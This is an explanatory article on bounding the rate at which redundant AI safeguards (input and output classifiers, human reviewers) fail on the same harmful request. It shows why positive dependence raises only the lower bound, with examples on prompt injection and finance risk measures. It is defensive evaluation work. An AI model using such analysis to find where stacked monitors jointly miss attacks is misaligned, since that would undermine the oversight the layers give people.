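# Why knowing that dependence is positive rarely tightens the upper bound on joint safeguard failure

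## What is known about joint failure when only the separate failure rates are known?

Joint failure is the event that several redundant safeguards all miss the same harmful case. A safeguard, or layer, is one protective component. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often put an input classifier in front of the model, which screens each request before the model answers it, and an output classifier behind the model, which screens the answer before the user sees it. Some add a human reviewer. Layers are redundant when any one of them suffices to stop the harm, so harm gets through only if all of them fail on the same case. (False alarms work the other way round, as Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, notes: any single layer can raise one, so stacking makes them more frequent. They are a separate cost, and joint failure leaves them out.)

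Engineers call this kind of stacking defence in depth, and the usual argument for it is that the failure probabilities multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent and harm requires all of them, ten such techniques fail together with probability 0.0000000001. That is one hundred-millionth of the single technique's failure probability, even though each technique in the stack is ten times more likely to fail.

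All of that gain comes from assuming independence, which the paper states openly. Without that assumption, the same ten techniques could fail together as often as one time in ten, which is worse than the single technique alone. The value of a stack therefore depends on its joint failure rate, which the separate rates confine to a range but do not determine. Learning that the failures tend to coincide raises the bottom of that range but leaves the top unchanged.

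### A running example

Suppose an input classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and an output classifier misses 2%. These are hypothetical round numbers.

A failure rate is the probability that one safeguard misses a harmful case, measured over a stated distribution of inputs, which is the mix of cases used in the test. A different mix can give a very different rate. Yang tested a layer of fixed text-matching rules that checks what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one collection of test cases and 52.9% in another, which covered a domain they did not target. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore requires evidence about failures to include a stated operating distribution. The 5% and 2% rates apply to one such distribution. If an attacker studies the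 classifiers and rewrites requests to get past them, the distribution changes and those rates may no longer hold.

Both rates must also be for the same distribution of requests. If one vendor measured the 5% on its own benchmark and another measured the 2% on a different one, there may be no population of requests on which both figures are true, in which case nothing below applies to them.

The 2% must also be the output classifier's miss rate over all harmful requests, including those the input classifier would have stopped. In a live system, the input classifier blocks those requests before they reach the output classifier. Measuring the output classifier only on the requests that get through therefore gives a conditional miss rate. The joint failure rate is then 5% times that rate, by the definition of conditional probability and with no assumption about independence. A team that runs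 both classifiers on every request in a test set and keeps the paired results can count the joint failures directly. The range matters when each safeguard's overall failure rate is known but no paired results are available.

### One free number

Write p₁ for the input classifier's failure rate, p₂ for the output classifier's, and J for the joint failure rate. Every harmful request falls into one of four cells:

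| | Output classifier misses | Output classifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input classifier misses** | J | p₁ − J | p₁ |
| **Input classifier catches** | p₂ − J | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + J | 1 − p₁ |
| **Total** | p₂ | 1 − p₂ | 1 |

The separate failure rates fix the table's row and column totals. Once J is also known, the other three cells follow by subtraction. J is therefore the only free number, and it fully determines the dependence between the two failures.

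*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report on risk analysis for Sandia National Laboratories, represents two failures as shapes inside a square of area one. The area of each shape is the probability of that failure. An analyst may move and deform the shapes as long as their areas stay the same, and only the size of their overlap matters for joint failure. This single number captures the dependence because the events are yes/no. Dependence between two continuous quantities, such as the scores that two classifiers assign before anyone applies a cut-off, can take infinitely many forms that no single number captures.

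### The Fréchet bounds

The input classifier misses every request that both classifiers miss, so J ≤ p₁. The same is true of the output classifier, so J ≤ p₂. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered guardrails around generative AI, uses this argument for any number of layers.

The joint failure rate J is a probability, so J ≥ 0. The probability that both classifiers catch the request is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + J, which also cannot be negative, so J ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

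Together:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These are the Fréchet bounds. According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole already had them in 1854. In *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935), Maurice Fréchet proved that they cannot be tightened without information about the dependence. In the running example, the lower bound is 0 because p₁ + p₂ − 1 is negative, and the upper bound is 2%.

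"Best possible" means that each end of the range can occur. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmful requests, the input classifier misses 500 and the output classifier misses 200. If all 200 of the output classifier's misses are among the input classifier's 500, then 200 requests get past both, which is 2%, the upper bound. This is nested failure, in which the weaker safeguard misses everything that the better one misses. If the classifiers have no misses in common, which is possible because their misses total only 700 of the 10,000 requests, then nothing gets past both, which is the lower bound.

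When two safeguards are so poor that their failure rates add up to more than one, some of their failures must coincide. For example, if two classifiers miss 60% and 70% of requests, at least 30% of requests must get past both, because the rates add up to 130%. In such cases the lower bound on joint failure is p₁ + p₂ − 1, which corresponds to failures that overlap as little as possible. For safeguards that anyone would want to deploy, the two rates usually add up to much less than one, so the lower bound is zero.

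At the upper bound of 2%, the two classifiers together are no better than the output classifier alone, and the separate rates cannot rule this out. The input classifier's 5% failure rate does not affect the bound, which would still be 2% if that rate were 3% or 40%. Srivastava recommends using the whole Fréchet range for any two controls on an AI system unless someone has demonstrated independence. For example, if the failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

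Failure rates are estimates, so an evaluator may have a range for each safeguard rather than a single number. Ferson and colleagues extend the bounds to that case, where the upper bound on joint failure is the smaller of the two ranges' upper ends. If the input classifier misses between 4% and 6% and the output classifier between 1% and 3%, joint failure can be as high as 3%. That figure reflects uncertainty about both the output classifier's failure rate and the dependence between the two classifiers. More testing of the output classifier on its own would narrow its range and bring the bound down towards its true failure rate, but not below it.

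### The independence product and phi

If the failures are independent, J equals the independence product, p₁p₂. In the running example this is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%, one twentieth of the upper bound. Since J can be anywhere from 0 to 2%, an evaluator who wrongly assumes independence could overestimate it by at most 0.1 percentage points but underestimate it by as much as 1.9.

To say how far a pair of safeguards departs from independence, researchers often use phi (φ). It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on two indicators that take the value 1 when the safeguard fails and 0 when it does not. The average of such an indicator is the failure rate p, its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of the product of the two indicators is J. Putting these into the textbook formula for correlation gives

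φ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and so

J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The joint failure rate J equals the product of the separate failure rates, which is its value under independence, plus a correction proportional to φ, the correlation between the failures. When the separate rates are fixed, J can be calculated from φ and φ from J.

Correlation coefficients run from −1 to +1 in principle, and it is tempting to read φ on that scale. That would be a mistake here. A φ of 1 requires the two safeguards to fail on exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one fails more often than the other. The largest φ that the failure rates permit is the one at nested failure. With p₁ now standing for the smaller rate and p₂ for the larger, Yang gives it as

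φ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ).

For failure rates of 2% and 5%, the maximum φ is about 0.62. In most fields a correlation of 0.62 would count as strong but far from complete, but here it means that the input classifier catches nothing that the other classifier misses. Yang therefore reports φ as a fraction of its maximum alongside the raw value. The smallest possible φ in this example is about −0.033.

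Overlooking these limits can produce an impossible joint probability. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, so φ must lie between −0.339 and 0.831. Putting φ = −1 into the identity gives a joint probability of −0.124.

Here are the two extremes of the running example, with independence between them, for 10,000 harmful requests:

| | Least overlap | Independence | Nested failure |
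|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers miss | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Only the input classifier misses | 500 | 490 | 300 |
| Only the output classifier misses | 200 | 190 | 0 |
| Both catch | 9,300 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| φ | −0.033 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Output classifier's miss rate on requests that got past the input classifier | 0% | 2% | 40% |

The last row may show most intuitively why dependence matters. In a live system, the output classifier receives only the requests that the input classifier has missed. Under nested failure it misses 40% of these, although its overall failure rate is 2% in all three columns. A 2% failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the output classifier will stop nearly everything that reaches it.

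Even a small φ can also raise the joint failure rate substantially. In the example the square root is about 0.0305, so φ = 0.1, which many people would dismiss as a weak correlation, raises the joint rate from 0.1% to about 0.4%. At φ = 0.3 it is about 1%, ten times the independence product. Relative to the independence product, the effect grows as the safeguards get better. For two layers with the same failure rate p, the joint rate is p² + φp(1 − p), which is roughly 1 + φ/p times the independence product when p is small. If each layer fails once in a thousand cases and φ is 0.1, the joint rate is about a hundred times the independence product.

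### More than two layers

For n layers with failure rates p₁, …, pₙ, the joint failure rate lies between max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest rate, and both limits are again attainable.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) states the same theorem for AI agents built from several components that must all succeed. For these agents, the lower bound is the concern, because when four components each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed rate of complete success is zero. For redundant safeguards, a lower bound of zero on joint failure is harmless, and the concern is how high the upper bound stays.

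*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a three-layer example with illustrative numbers for direct prompt injection, in which a user writes instructions meant to override the developer's. The model refuses 60% of these attacks, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The miss rates are therefore 40%, 30% and 50%, and multiplying them gives a joint miss rate of 6% if the layers fail independently. The Fréchet bounds on the joint miss rate are 0 and 30%, where the upper bound is the input classifier's miss rate.

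An extra layer therefore lowers the independence product but may not change the upper bound. If we add a human reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests to the running example, the product drops tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the upper bound stays at 2%. The bound would fall only if the reviewer missed fewer than 2% of the requests, a lower miss rate than either classifier has.

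## What does knowing that dependence is positive change?

Evaluators usually know something about dependence. If one company trained both classifiers on the same collection of harmful requests, the two probably miss some of the same requests. Ferson and colleagues make the same point about machine parts with similar manufacturing and repair histories. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the two failures are positively dependent, but not how strongly.

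In the running example, with failure rates of 5% and 2%, the joint failure rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 2%. Knowing that dependence is positive raises the lower bound to 0.1%, the product of the two rates under independence, but leaves the upper bound at 2%. The worst case, nested failure, is itself a case of positive dependence, so it remains possible.

### Positive quadrant dependence

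Classifiers usually produce scores, and developers choose a cut-off. Suppose each of two classifiers scores every request for how harmless it looks and blocks anything at or below its cut-off. It misses a harmful request when the score is above the cut-off. X and Y denote the two scores.

Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, set out three successively stronger definitions of positive dependence between two variables. The weakest is positive quadrant dependence, which requires that

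P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) ≥ P(X ≤ x) P(Y ≤ y) for all x and y.

Two low scores then coincide at least as often as they would under independence, whatever the thresholds. The same holds for two high scores. P(X > x, Y > y) equals 1 − P(X ≤ x) − P(Y ≤ y) + P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y). Multiplying out P(X > x) P(Y > y) gives the same expression with P(X ≤ x) P(Y ≤ y) as its last term, so the gap between the joint probability and the product is the same for high scores as for low ones. If the scores have this property, the probability of joint failure is at least the independence product at every pair of thresholds the developers might choose.

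A positive correlation between the scores would not be enough. An example from Kimeldorf and Sampson (1989), in *A Framework for Positive Dependence*, makes the difference plain if we read its numbers as classifier scores:

| Share of harmful requests | First classifier's score | Second classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the scores is positive, at about 0.05. With both cut-offs at 0.5, the first classifier misses the 10% of requests in the bottom row and the second misses the 45% in the middle row. No request gets past both, whereas 4.5% would if the misses were independent. To raise the lower bound on joint failure, an evaluator therefore needs to know that the failures themselves are positively correlated at the cut-offs in use, because a positive correlation between scores is not enough.

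### Association

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, wanted to bound the reliability of systems whose components do not fail independently. Their Boeing report, and the journal version, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), start from three conditions on a pair of variables S and T, in rising order of strength:

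- Cov(S, T) ≥ 0.
- Cov(f(S), g(T)) ≥ 0 for all non-decreasing functions f and g.
- Cov(f(S, T), g(S, T)) ≥ 0 for all functions f and g that are non-decreasing in each argument.

Ahmed, Langberg, León and Proschan note in *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* (1978) that the condition on f(S) and g(T) is equivalent to positive quadrant dependence. Association is the condition on f(S, T) and g(S, T), and it extends to any number of variables. T₁, …, Tₙ are associated if every two non-decreasing functions of the whole list have non-negative covariance. Independent variables are associated. In all these definitions, "positive" means "no less than under independence".

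### Two yes/no failures

For safeguards that either catch a request or miss it, this ladder of definitions collapses to a single inequality. Let X now be 1 when the input classifier misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and let Y do the same for the output classifier. The only threshold that matters for such a variable is the one between 0 and 1. Positive quadrant dependence therefore reduces to

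J ≥ p₁p₂.

The same inequality makes the covariance of the two indicators, J − p₁p₂, non-negative, and so it also makes φ non-negative.

Association looks more demanding, because it covers every pair of non-decreasing functions. Esary and colleagues first prove that it is enough to check functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Two failure indicators have just six non-decreasing functions of that kind, which correspond to these events:

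- nothing (the function is always 0)
- both classifiers miss
- the input classifier misses
- the output classifier misses
- at least one classifier misses
- anything at all (the function is always 1)

In every pair of these events except "the input classifier misses" and "the output classifier misses", one event implies the other. For example, if both classifiers miss, then at least one does. When an event A implies an event B, the probability of both is P(A), which is at least P(A)P(B), so their covariance cannot be negative. The only remaining pair is the two individual misses, whose covariance is non-negative exactly when J ≥ p₁p₂. Two yes/no failures with non-negative covariance are therefore associated.

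Dividing the inequality by p₁ gives J/p₁ ≥ p₂. So in a live system, the output classifier's miss rate on the requests that reach it is at least its overall rate of 2%, and would be 40% if the failures were nested.

### Why only the lower bound moves

**Claim.** If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the failures are positively dependent, then

p₁p₂ ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂),

and neither limit can be tightened without further information.

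Two failures are positively dependent, by definition, when the probability that both occur is at least p₁p₂. This lower limit is reached when the failures are independent. It is never below the old Fréchet lower bound, because (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≥ 0 rearranges to p₁p₂ ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The upper limit holds as before. The only question is whether positive dependence stops J from reaching it. Under nested failure J equals the smaller of the two rates. The product p₁p₂ is that smaller rate multiplied by the larger one, which is at most 1, so J ≥ p₁p₂. Nested failure thus satisfies the definition of positive dependence, and the upper limit stands. ∎

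For two yes/no failures, no stronger notion of positive dependence is available to tighten the bound, because association and quadrant dependence coincide. The following argument shows why nested failure is associated, and it also works for many layers and for scores. In the running example, nested failure allows only three outcomes: both classifiers catch the request, only the input classifier misses it, or both miss it. In that order, the outcomes form a chain in which each step adds a failure and removes none. Any two non-decreasing functions therefore rise or stay level together along the chain, so their covariance is non-negative by Chebyshev's inequality for monotone functions. Esary and colleagues treat nested failure as one extreme of association and independence as the other.

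Kimeldorf and Sampson turned the observation into a requirement. They list seven conditions that a property of two variables should meet to count as positive dependence. Three of these are that the property implies positive quadrant dependence, that independent variables have it, and that every distribution at the upper Fréchet bound has it, because these are the most positively dependent distributions possible. They find that quadrant dependence, association and the still stronger total positivity of order 2 meet all seven. For two safeguards, the three conditions above give both ends of the range of J, whichever positive dependence property the evaluator has in mind. J is at least the product of the two failure rates, which independence attains, and can be as high as the smaller failure rate, which nested failure attains.

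Information about dependence lowers the upper bound only if it rules out nested failure and cases arbitrarily close to it. (A single request that the output classifier misses and the input classifier catches breaks perfect nesting, but the bound falls only by the share of such requests.) Much of what an evaluator might learn about positive dependence does not rule these cases out. If a study establishes that φ is at least 0.1 in the running example, joint failure is at least about 0.4% and still at most 2%. If it establishes that φ is at least 0.3, the range is about 1% to 2%. Better evidence of this kind narrows the range by raising the lower end, while the upper end stays at 2%.

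An upper limit on φ can lower the upper bound on joint failure. If φ is at most 0.1, for example, joint failure is at most about 0.4%. Knowing that the dependence is negative means knowing that φ is at most zero, which lowers the bound to the product of the individual failure probabilities.

The sign of the dependence, like the failure rates, is specific to an input distribution, so showing that dependence is positive for each kind of request does not show that it is positive for the mixture. Suppose half of the harmful requests are in plain English and half are in encoded text. On plain English, the input classifier misses nothing and the output classifier misses 4%. On encoded text, the input classifier misses 10% and the output classifier misses nothing. Within each half, the failures are trivially independent because one classifier never fails, and independence satisfies the definition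 of positive dependence. Over the whole mixture, the failure rates are the same 5% and 2% as before, but the joint failure rate is 0, below the product of 0.1%. Ahmed and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, using two continuous variables, with a different one fixed at zero in each part of the mixture.

### How much of the range does a positive sign remove?

When the two rates add up to no more than 1, the range without dependence information runs from 0 to the smaller rate. A positive sign removes the part below p₁p₂. As a share of the whole range, that is

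p₁p₂ / min(p₁, p₂) = max(p₁, p₂),

which is simply the larger of the two failure rates. In the running example it is 5%, so 95% of the range survives.

| Failure rates | Range, sign unknown | Range, sign positive | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 0 to 30% | 12% to 30% | 40% |
| 5% and 2% | 0 to 2% | 0.1% to 2% | 5% |
| 1% and 1% | 0 to 1% | 0.01% to 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0 to 0.1% | 0.0001% to 0.1% | 0.1% |
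| 95% and 2% | 0 to 2% | 1.9% to 2% | 95% |

Knowing that dependence is positive is less useful when the safeguards are better. It rules out only joint failure probabilities below the independence product, and that product is already small when failures are rare. In the running example, φ can range from −0.033 to 0.62, and a positive sign rules out only the values below zero, which make up 5% of that range.

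The bottom row of the table is an odd case because one safeguard misses nearly everything. Knowing that dependence is positive then narrows the joint failure rate to almost a single value, but it also shows that the weak safeguard adds almost nothing. With failure rates of 95% and 2%, at least 1.9% of harmful requests get past both safeguards, compared with 2% for the better one alone.

If the rates add up to more than 1, the old lower bound is above zero, and the share of the range that is lost equals one minus the smaller rate. For classifiers that miss 60% and 70%, the range shrinks from 30%–60% to 42%–60%, which is 40% narrower. Two safeguards with the same failure rate lose at most half of their range, and they lose half only if each fails half the time.

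Raising the lower bound from 0 to 0.1% removes only a small share of the range, but it may matter a great deal to a developer who is aiming for 0.05%. If the failures are positively dependent, no stack with these two failure rates can meet that target on that distribution of requests, and the evaluator can reject the claim without running any paired tests. Refuting claims like this is the one real use of the new lower bound. Knowing that dependence is positive cannot confirm a target, because a developer who promises 1% might be right or might be off by a factor of two, and the sign does not help to tell which.

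### More layers and uncertain rates

With more than two safeguards, "positively dependent" needs more care. Ahmed and colleagues study positive orthant dependence, which for n variables requires that

P(X₁ > x₁, …, Xₙ > xₙ) ≥ P(X₁ > x₁) × … × P(Xₙ > xₙ)

at all thresholds. Applied to failure indicators, it puts the joint failure rate at or above the product of all n failure rates. Association implies it. To see why for failures, take "layer 1 fails" as one non-decreasing function and "layers 2 to n all fail" as the other. Their non-negative covariance means that the probability of all n failing is at least p₁ times the probability that the remaining layers all fail. Repeating the step on those layers gives the full product.

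If every layer's failures nest inside those of the next-worst layer, the outcomes again form a chain, so the failures are associated and the joint failure rate equals the smallest separate rate. The range for n positively dependent layers is therefore

p₁p₂…pₙ ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Adding the human reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests to the running example changes the range to 0.01% to 2%. Whenever the old lower bound is zero, knowing that dependence is positive removes a share of the range equal to the product of all the failure rates except the smallest, here 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Each extra layer therefore reduces that share. For the three layers against prompt injection from Darapaneni and colleagues, with miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50%, knowing the sign narrows the range from 0–30% to 6–30%.

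A team that measures φ for every pair of layers and never finds it negative has not established this lower bound, because joint failure can still be below the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Ahmed and colleagues give a counterexample that can be restated directly in terms of safeguards. Suppose there are eight equally likely types of harmful request. Layer A misses types 1 to 4, layer B misses types 1, 2, 5 and 6, and layer C misses types 3 to 6. Each layer misses half of all requests and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as under independence. Yet no request gets past all three layers, whereas the product would be one in eight.

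The definition also has a second version, with "at most" in place of "greater than" inside each probability. The two versions are equivalent for two variables, as shown above for Lehmann's definition, but not for three. Suppose that all three layers fail on a quarter of requests, and that exactly one fails on the rest, with each layer failing alone on a quarter of requests. Each layer then fails half the time. All three fail together on 25% of requests, twice the 12.5% product of their failure rates, so the condition on failures holds. The product of their success rates is also 12.5%, but they never all succeed together, so the condition on successes does not hold. The condition on failures is the relevant one for the joint failure of redundant safeguards. Association implies both conditions.

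Knowing the sign narrows the bounds even less when an evaluator has only a range for each failure rate. The upper bound still comes from the upper ends of the ranges, and Ferson and colleagues take the new lower bound from the lower ends. In their example, one event has a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and the other between 0.00025 and 0.00035. The joint probability is between 0 and 0.00035 without a sign and between 0.000000375 and 0.00035 with a positive sign, so the sign removes about a thousandth of the range. With the earlier ranges of 4% to 6% for the input classifier and 1% to 3% for the output classifier, positively dependent failures coincide on between 0.04% and 3% of harmful requests. The sign removes a little over 1% of the original 0% to 3% range, compared with 5% when the rates were exact.

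### The same asymmetry in finance

Insurers and banks face a related problem. They often know the distribution of each risk in a portfolio fairly well but know much less about how the risks move together, and regulators want to know how large the total loss could be. In *Reducing model risk via positive and negative dependence assumptions*, Bignozzi, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2015) derived bounds on Value-at-Risk and on convex risk measures for this situation. Value-at-Risk is the loss that the portfolio stays below with a stated probability, such as 99%. Convex risk measures include expected shortfall, which is roughly the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In their model, assuming positive dependence raises the best possible lower bound but leaves the worst-case upper bound unchanged. For convex risk measures, assuming negative dependence lowers the upper bound and barely changes the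 lower one.

*Risk bounds and partial dependence information*, a survey by Rüschendorf, states the same general lesson, that positive dependence information raises lower risk bounds but "typically not the upper risk bounds". In one example with eight risks whose distributions are known, the 99% expected shortfall of the total lies between 12.00 and 38.27 when nothing is known about dependence. The lower bound is the average total loss, which would require the risks to offset one another completely. Assuming a strong form of positive dependence raises it to 19.56, which removes more than a quarter of the range, compared with 5% in the running example. If the eight risks are at least as dependent as two independent groups of four whose members move in lockstep, the lower bound rises to 29.15. The upper bound stays at 38.27 throughout because that is the value when all eight risks move in lockstep,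 which satisfies every one of these assumptions. Lockstep among the risks corresponds to nested failure among safeguards.

The word "typically" is needed because the nested-failure argument does not fully apply to Value-at-Risk, where lockstep is usually not the worst case. Rüschendorf reports that the worst-case value is often at least twice the lockstep value and involves negative dependence among the largest losses. Positive dependence can exclude such arrangements. The survey accordingly describes the upper Value-at-Risk bounds of Bignozzi and colleagues as slightly improved, although their own abstract describes them as unchanged. *VaR bounds for joint portfolios with dependence constraints* (Puccetti, Rüschendorf and Manko, 2016) also derives an upper bound from positive dependence information. The joint failure of redundant safeguards is simpler because its worst case is always nested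 failure.

### Quoting the product as an estimate

If the two classifiers' failures are positively dependent, the 0.1% joint failure rate calculated by assuming independence is the lowest that their separate failure rates allow, and the true rate could be twenty times higher. Out of a million harmful requests, at least 1,000 would be expected to get through, and possibly 20,000. Developers commonly concede that their classifiers probably share some weaknesses, but still treat the independent calculation as a reasonable approximation and say only that the true rate may differ somewhat.

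Before the developer conceded that dependence is positive, the 0.1% estimate could have been too low or too high, since the failures might have tended not to occur together. Positive dependence rules out the possibility that the estimate is too high. This narrows the range only by removing failure probabilities below 0.1%.

The habit may come partly from systems in which every part has to work. There the product inequality applies to the parts' successes, so multiplying their reliabilities gives a figure that the system's true reliability can only match or exceed. Esary and colleagues wanted a conservative bound like this, and they recommend it as an approximation partly for that reason. With redundant safeguards the inequality applies to failures, so multiplying the failure rates can understate the risk that all the safeguards fail together. A developer who knows only the two failure rates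 and that dependence is positive can't publish an upper bound on joint failure lower than the output classifier's 2%.

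## When does positive dependence lower an upper bound?

Joint failure is most likely when the failures are nested, and nested failures are positively dependent. Other probabilities involving the same failures can be highest when the failures tend not to occur together. Positive dependence rules out that arrangement and so lowers the upper bound, though usually by very little when failures are rare.

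### When a single failure is enough

Suppose that each classifier in the running example guards against a different harm. If the input classifier misses an attack, the attacker takes control of the model, and if the output classifier misses it, the model leaks private data. Something then goes wrong whenever at least one of them misses. Adding the two failure rates counts the joint failures twice, so the probability of at least one failure is

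p₁ + p₂ − J.

The joint failure rate J now has a minus sign, so a lower limit on J gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate. With no information about dependence, J could be 0 and the system could fail on 7% of attacks. If the failures are positively dependent, J is at least p₁p₂, or 0.1%, and the upper bound falls to p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, or 6.9%. Independent failures produce exactly that rate, so knowing only that dependence is positive cannot lower the bound further. The lower bound stays at 5%, which occurs when the failures are nested.

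False alarms follow the same formula, with the rates at which the classifiers wrongly block harmless requests in place of the miss rates.

The reduction is p₁p₂, which is small when failures are rare, but it grows with the number of components. If the successes of n components are positively dependent, all of them succeed at least as often as the product of their success rates, so the system fails with probability at most

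1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Some agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* have four components that each succeed 75% of the time. Knowing that dependence is positive raises their guaranteed rate of complete success from zero to about 32%. With fifty components that each fail 2% of the time, it lowers the upper bound on system failure from 100% to about 64%.

Reliability engineers use this bound routinely. They draw a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to make a system fail, and list its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that cause that failure. PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, the documentation for a fault-tree program, works through a system whose three cut sets have probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. Adding them gives an upper bound of 0.21 on system failure. The formula above, which engineers call the Esary–Proschan method, gives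 0.1963, and the exact probability is 0.1855. The method overestimates here because cut sets that share a component tend to occur together.

Evidence of stronger positive dependence lowers this upper bound further. In the running example, if φ is at least 0.3, then J is at least about 1%, so the share of attacks that at least one classifier misses is at most about 6%.

### Two-out-of-three voting

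A developer worried about false alarms might run three classifiers and block a request only when at least two flag it. A harmful request then gets through when at least two miss it. Suppose each classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, and let V be the share that at least two miss.

On average, the three classifiers together make 3p misses per harmful request. Every request that gets through uses up at least two of these, so 2V ≤ 3p and

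V ≤ 3p/2.

With p = 10%, up to 15% of harmful requests could get through, so voting could do worse than any single classifier. This happens if the classifiers always miss in pairs, and each pair misses a different 5% of harmful requests, which the third classifier catches.

Positive orthant dependence excludes that arrangement, because it requires all three classifiers to miss the same request with probability at least p³. A request that all three miss uses up three misses, one more than it needs to get through. Taking these surplus misses out of the total gives 2V ≤ 3p − p³, and so

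V ≤ (3p − p³)/2.

For p = 10%, that is 14.95%, a reduction of one twentieth of a percentage point. To confirm that the bound can go no lower, we need an arrangement that reaches it and satisfies the assumption. The middle column below does both:

| Out of 10,000 harmful requests | Worst case, no dependence information | Worst case, positive orthant dependence | Worst case, association (rounded) |
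|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier misses | 8,500 | 8,505 | 8,526 |
| Exactly one misses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One given pair misses, the third catches | 500 | 495 | 474 |
| All three miss | 0 | 10 | 53 |
| At least two miss | 1,500 | 1,495 | 1,474 |

In the middle column, each classifier misses the required 495 + 495 + 10 = 1,000 requests. Each pair jointly misses 505, more than the 100 expected under independence, and all three jointly miss 10, exactly the number expected under independence. The corresponding condition on successes also holds, since all three catch 8,505 requests, more than the 7,290 expected under independence.

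The pairs in the first column also pass the test for positive dependence, because each pair jointly misses 500 requests. A team that has shown only that every pair is positively dependent therefore gets no reduction in the upper bound.

Association, the stronger property, helps slightly more. It requires all three classifiers to miss together at least as often as the joint miss rate of any pair multiplied by p. Write t for the rate at which all three miss. The three pairs' joint miss rates add up to V + 2t, because a request that all three miss belongs to every pair. Adding the three requirements gives 3t ≥ p(V + 2t), and combining this with 2V ≤ 3p − t gives

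V ≤ p(3 − 2p)/(2 − p),

or about 14.7% for p = 10%. The last column of the table reaches it. If the misses were independent, only 2.8% of harmful requests would get through, so a developer who quotes that figure could be wrong by a factor of five even after establishing association.

The surplus-miss argument is an instance of a general method. Rüschendorf (2017), in *Improved Hoeffding–Fréchet bounds and applications to VaR estimates*, proves a duality theorem for upper bounds under positive orthant dependence. For yes/no failures, the method looks for an inequality that holds for every possible outcome and bounds the harmful event from above by a sum of single-layer terms, minus non-negative multiples of events in which several given layers all miss. Averaging both sides gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, because the separate rates fix the single-layer terms and positive dependence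 guarantees a minimum probability for each subtracted event. The best inequality of this form gives the exact upper bound. For voting, subtracting one half when all three layers miss lowers the bound by p³/2.

### Total losses

The Value-at-Risk of a total loss is usually not highest when the individual losses move in lockstep. Suppose that each of two investments has a 1% chance of a bad year, in which it loses between 1 and 3 million, with every amount in that range equally likely. In other years it loses less than 1 million. If the losses move in lockstep, both investments have their bad years together and lose at least 1 million each. The 99% Value-at-Risk, which is the total loss that they reach or exceed with probability 1%, is then 2 million.

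If the bad years still coincide but the order within them is reversed, a loss of 3 million on one investment coincides with a loss of 1 million on the other. The total is then 4 million in every bad year, so the loss with a 1% chance doubles. The average loss in a bad year is 4 million under both arrangements. Reversing the order raises the mildest losses to that average and lowers the most severe ones, whose size doesn't affect Value-at-Risk, to it. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) states the general result that the worst case for two risks pairs the largest losses in one risk's upper tail with the smallest losses in the other's.

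Positive dependence rules out the reversed arrangement, because the two investments never both lose more than 2 million in it, but it barely lowers the upper bound. A total loss above 4 million requires at least one investment to lose more than 2 million, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. By the formula for any-component failure, the chance that at least one does is at most 1% if the sign of the dependence is unknown and 0.9975% if it is positive. Solving for the total loss that has at most a 1% chance of being exceeded lowers the bound from 4 million to about 3.995 million.

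Larger portfolios show the same pattern. In an example from Rüschendorf's survey with 648 identical heavy-tailed risks, the 99% Value-at-Risk is 5,832 if all the risks move in lockstep and 12,302 in the worst case. The survey finds that positive dependence assumptions improve such upper bounds only slightly.

Assumptions of positive dependence can raise the lower bounds on Value-at-Risk a great deal, but only if they specify more than the sign. For eight risks of the same kind, the lower bound on the 99% Value-at-Risk is 9 when nothing is known about dependence, which is the Value-at-Risk of one risk alone. The bound rises to 18 if the eight are assumed to be at least as dependent as four independent pairs, with the members of each pair in lockstep. It rises to 36 if the pairs are replaced by two independent groups of four, and to 72 if all eight are in lockstep. Positive orthant dependence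 alone leaves the bound at 9. *Mass transportation and risk bounds under dependence uncertainty* (Rüschendorf, 2024) repeats that conclusion. Knowing only the sign therefore helps less here than it does for joint failure, where it raises the lower bound.

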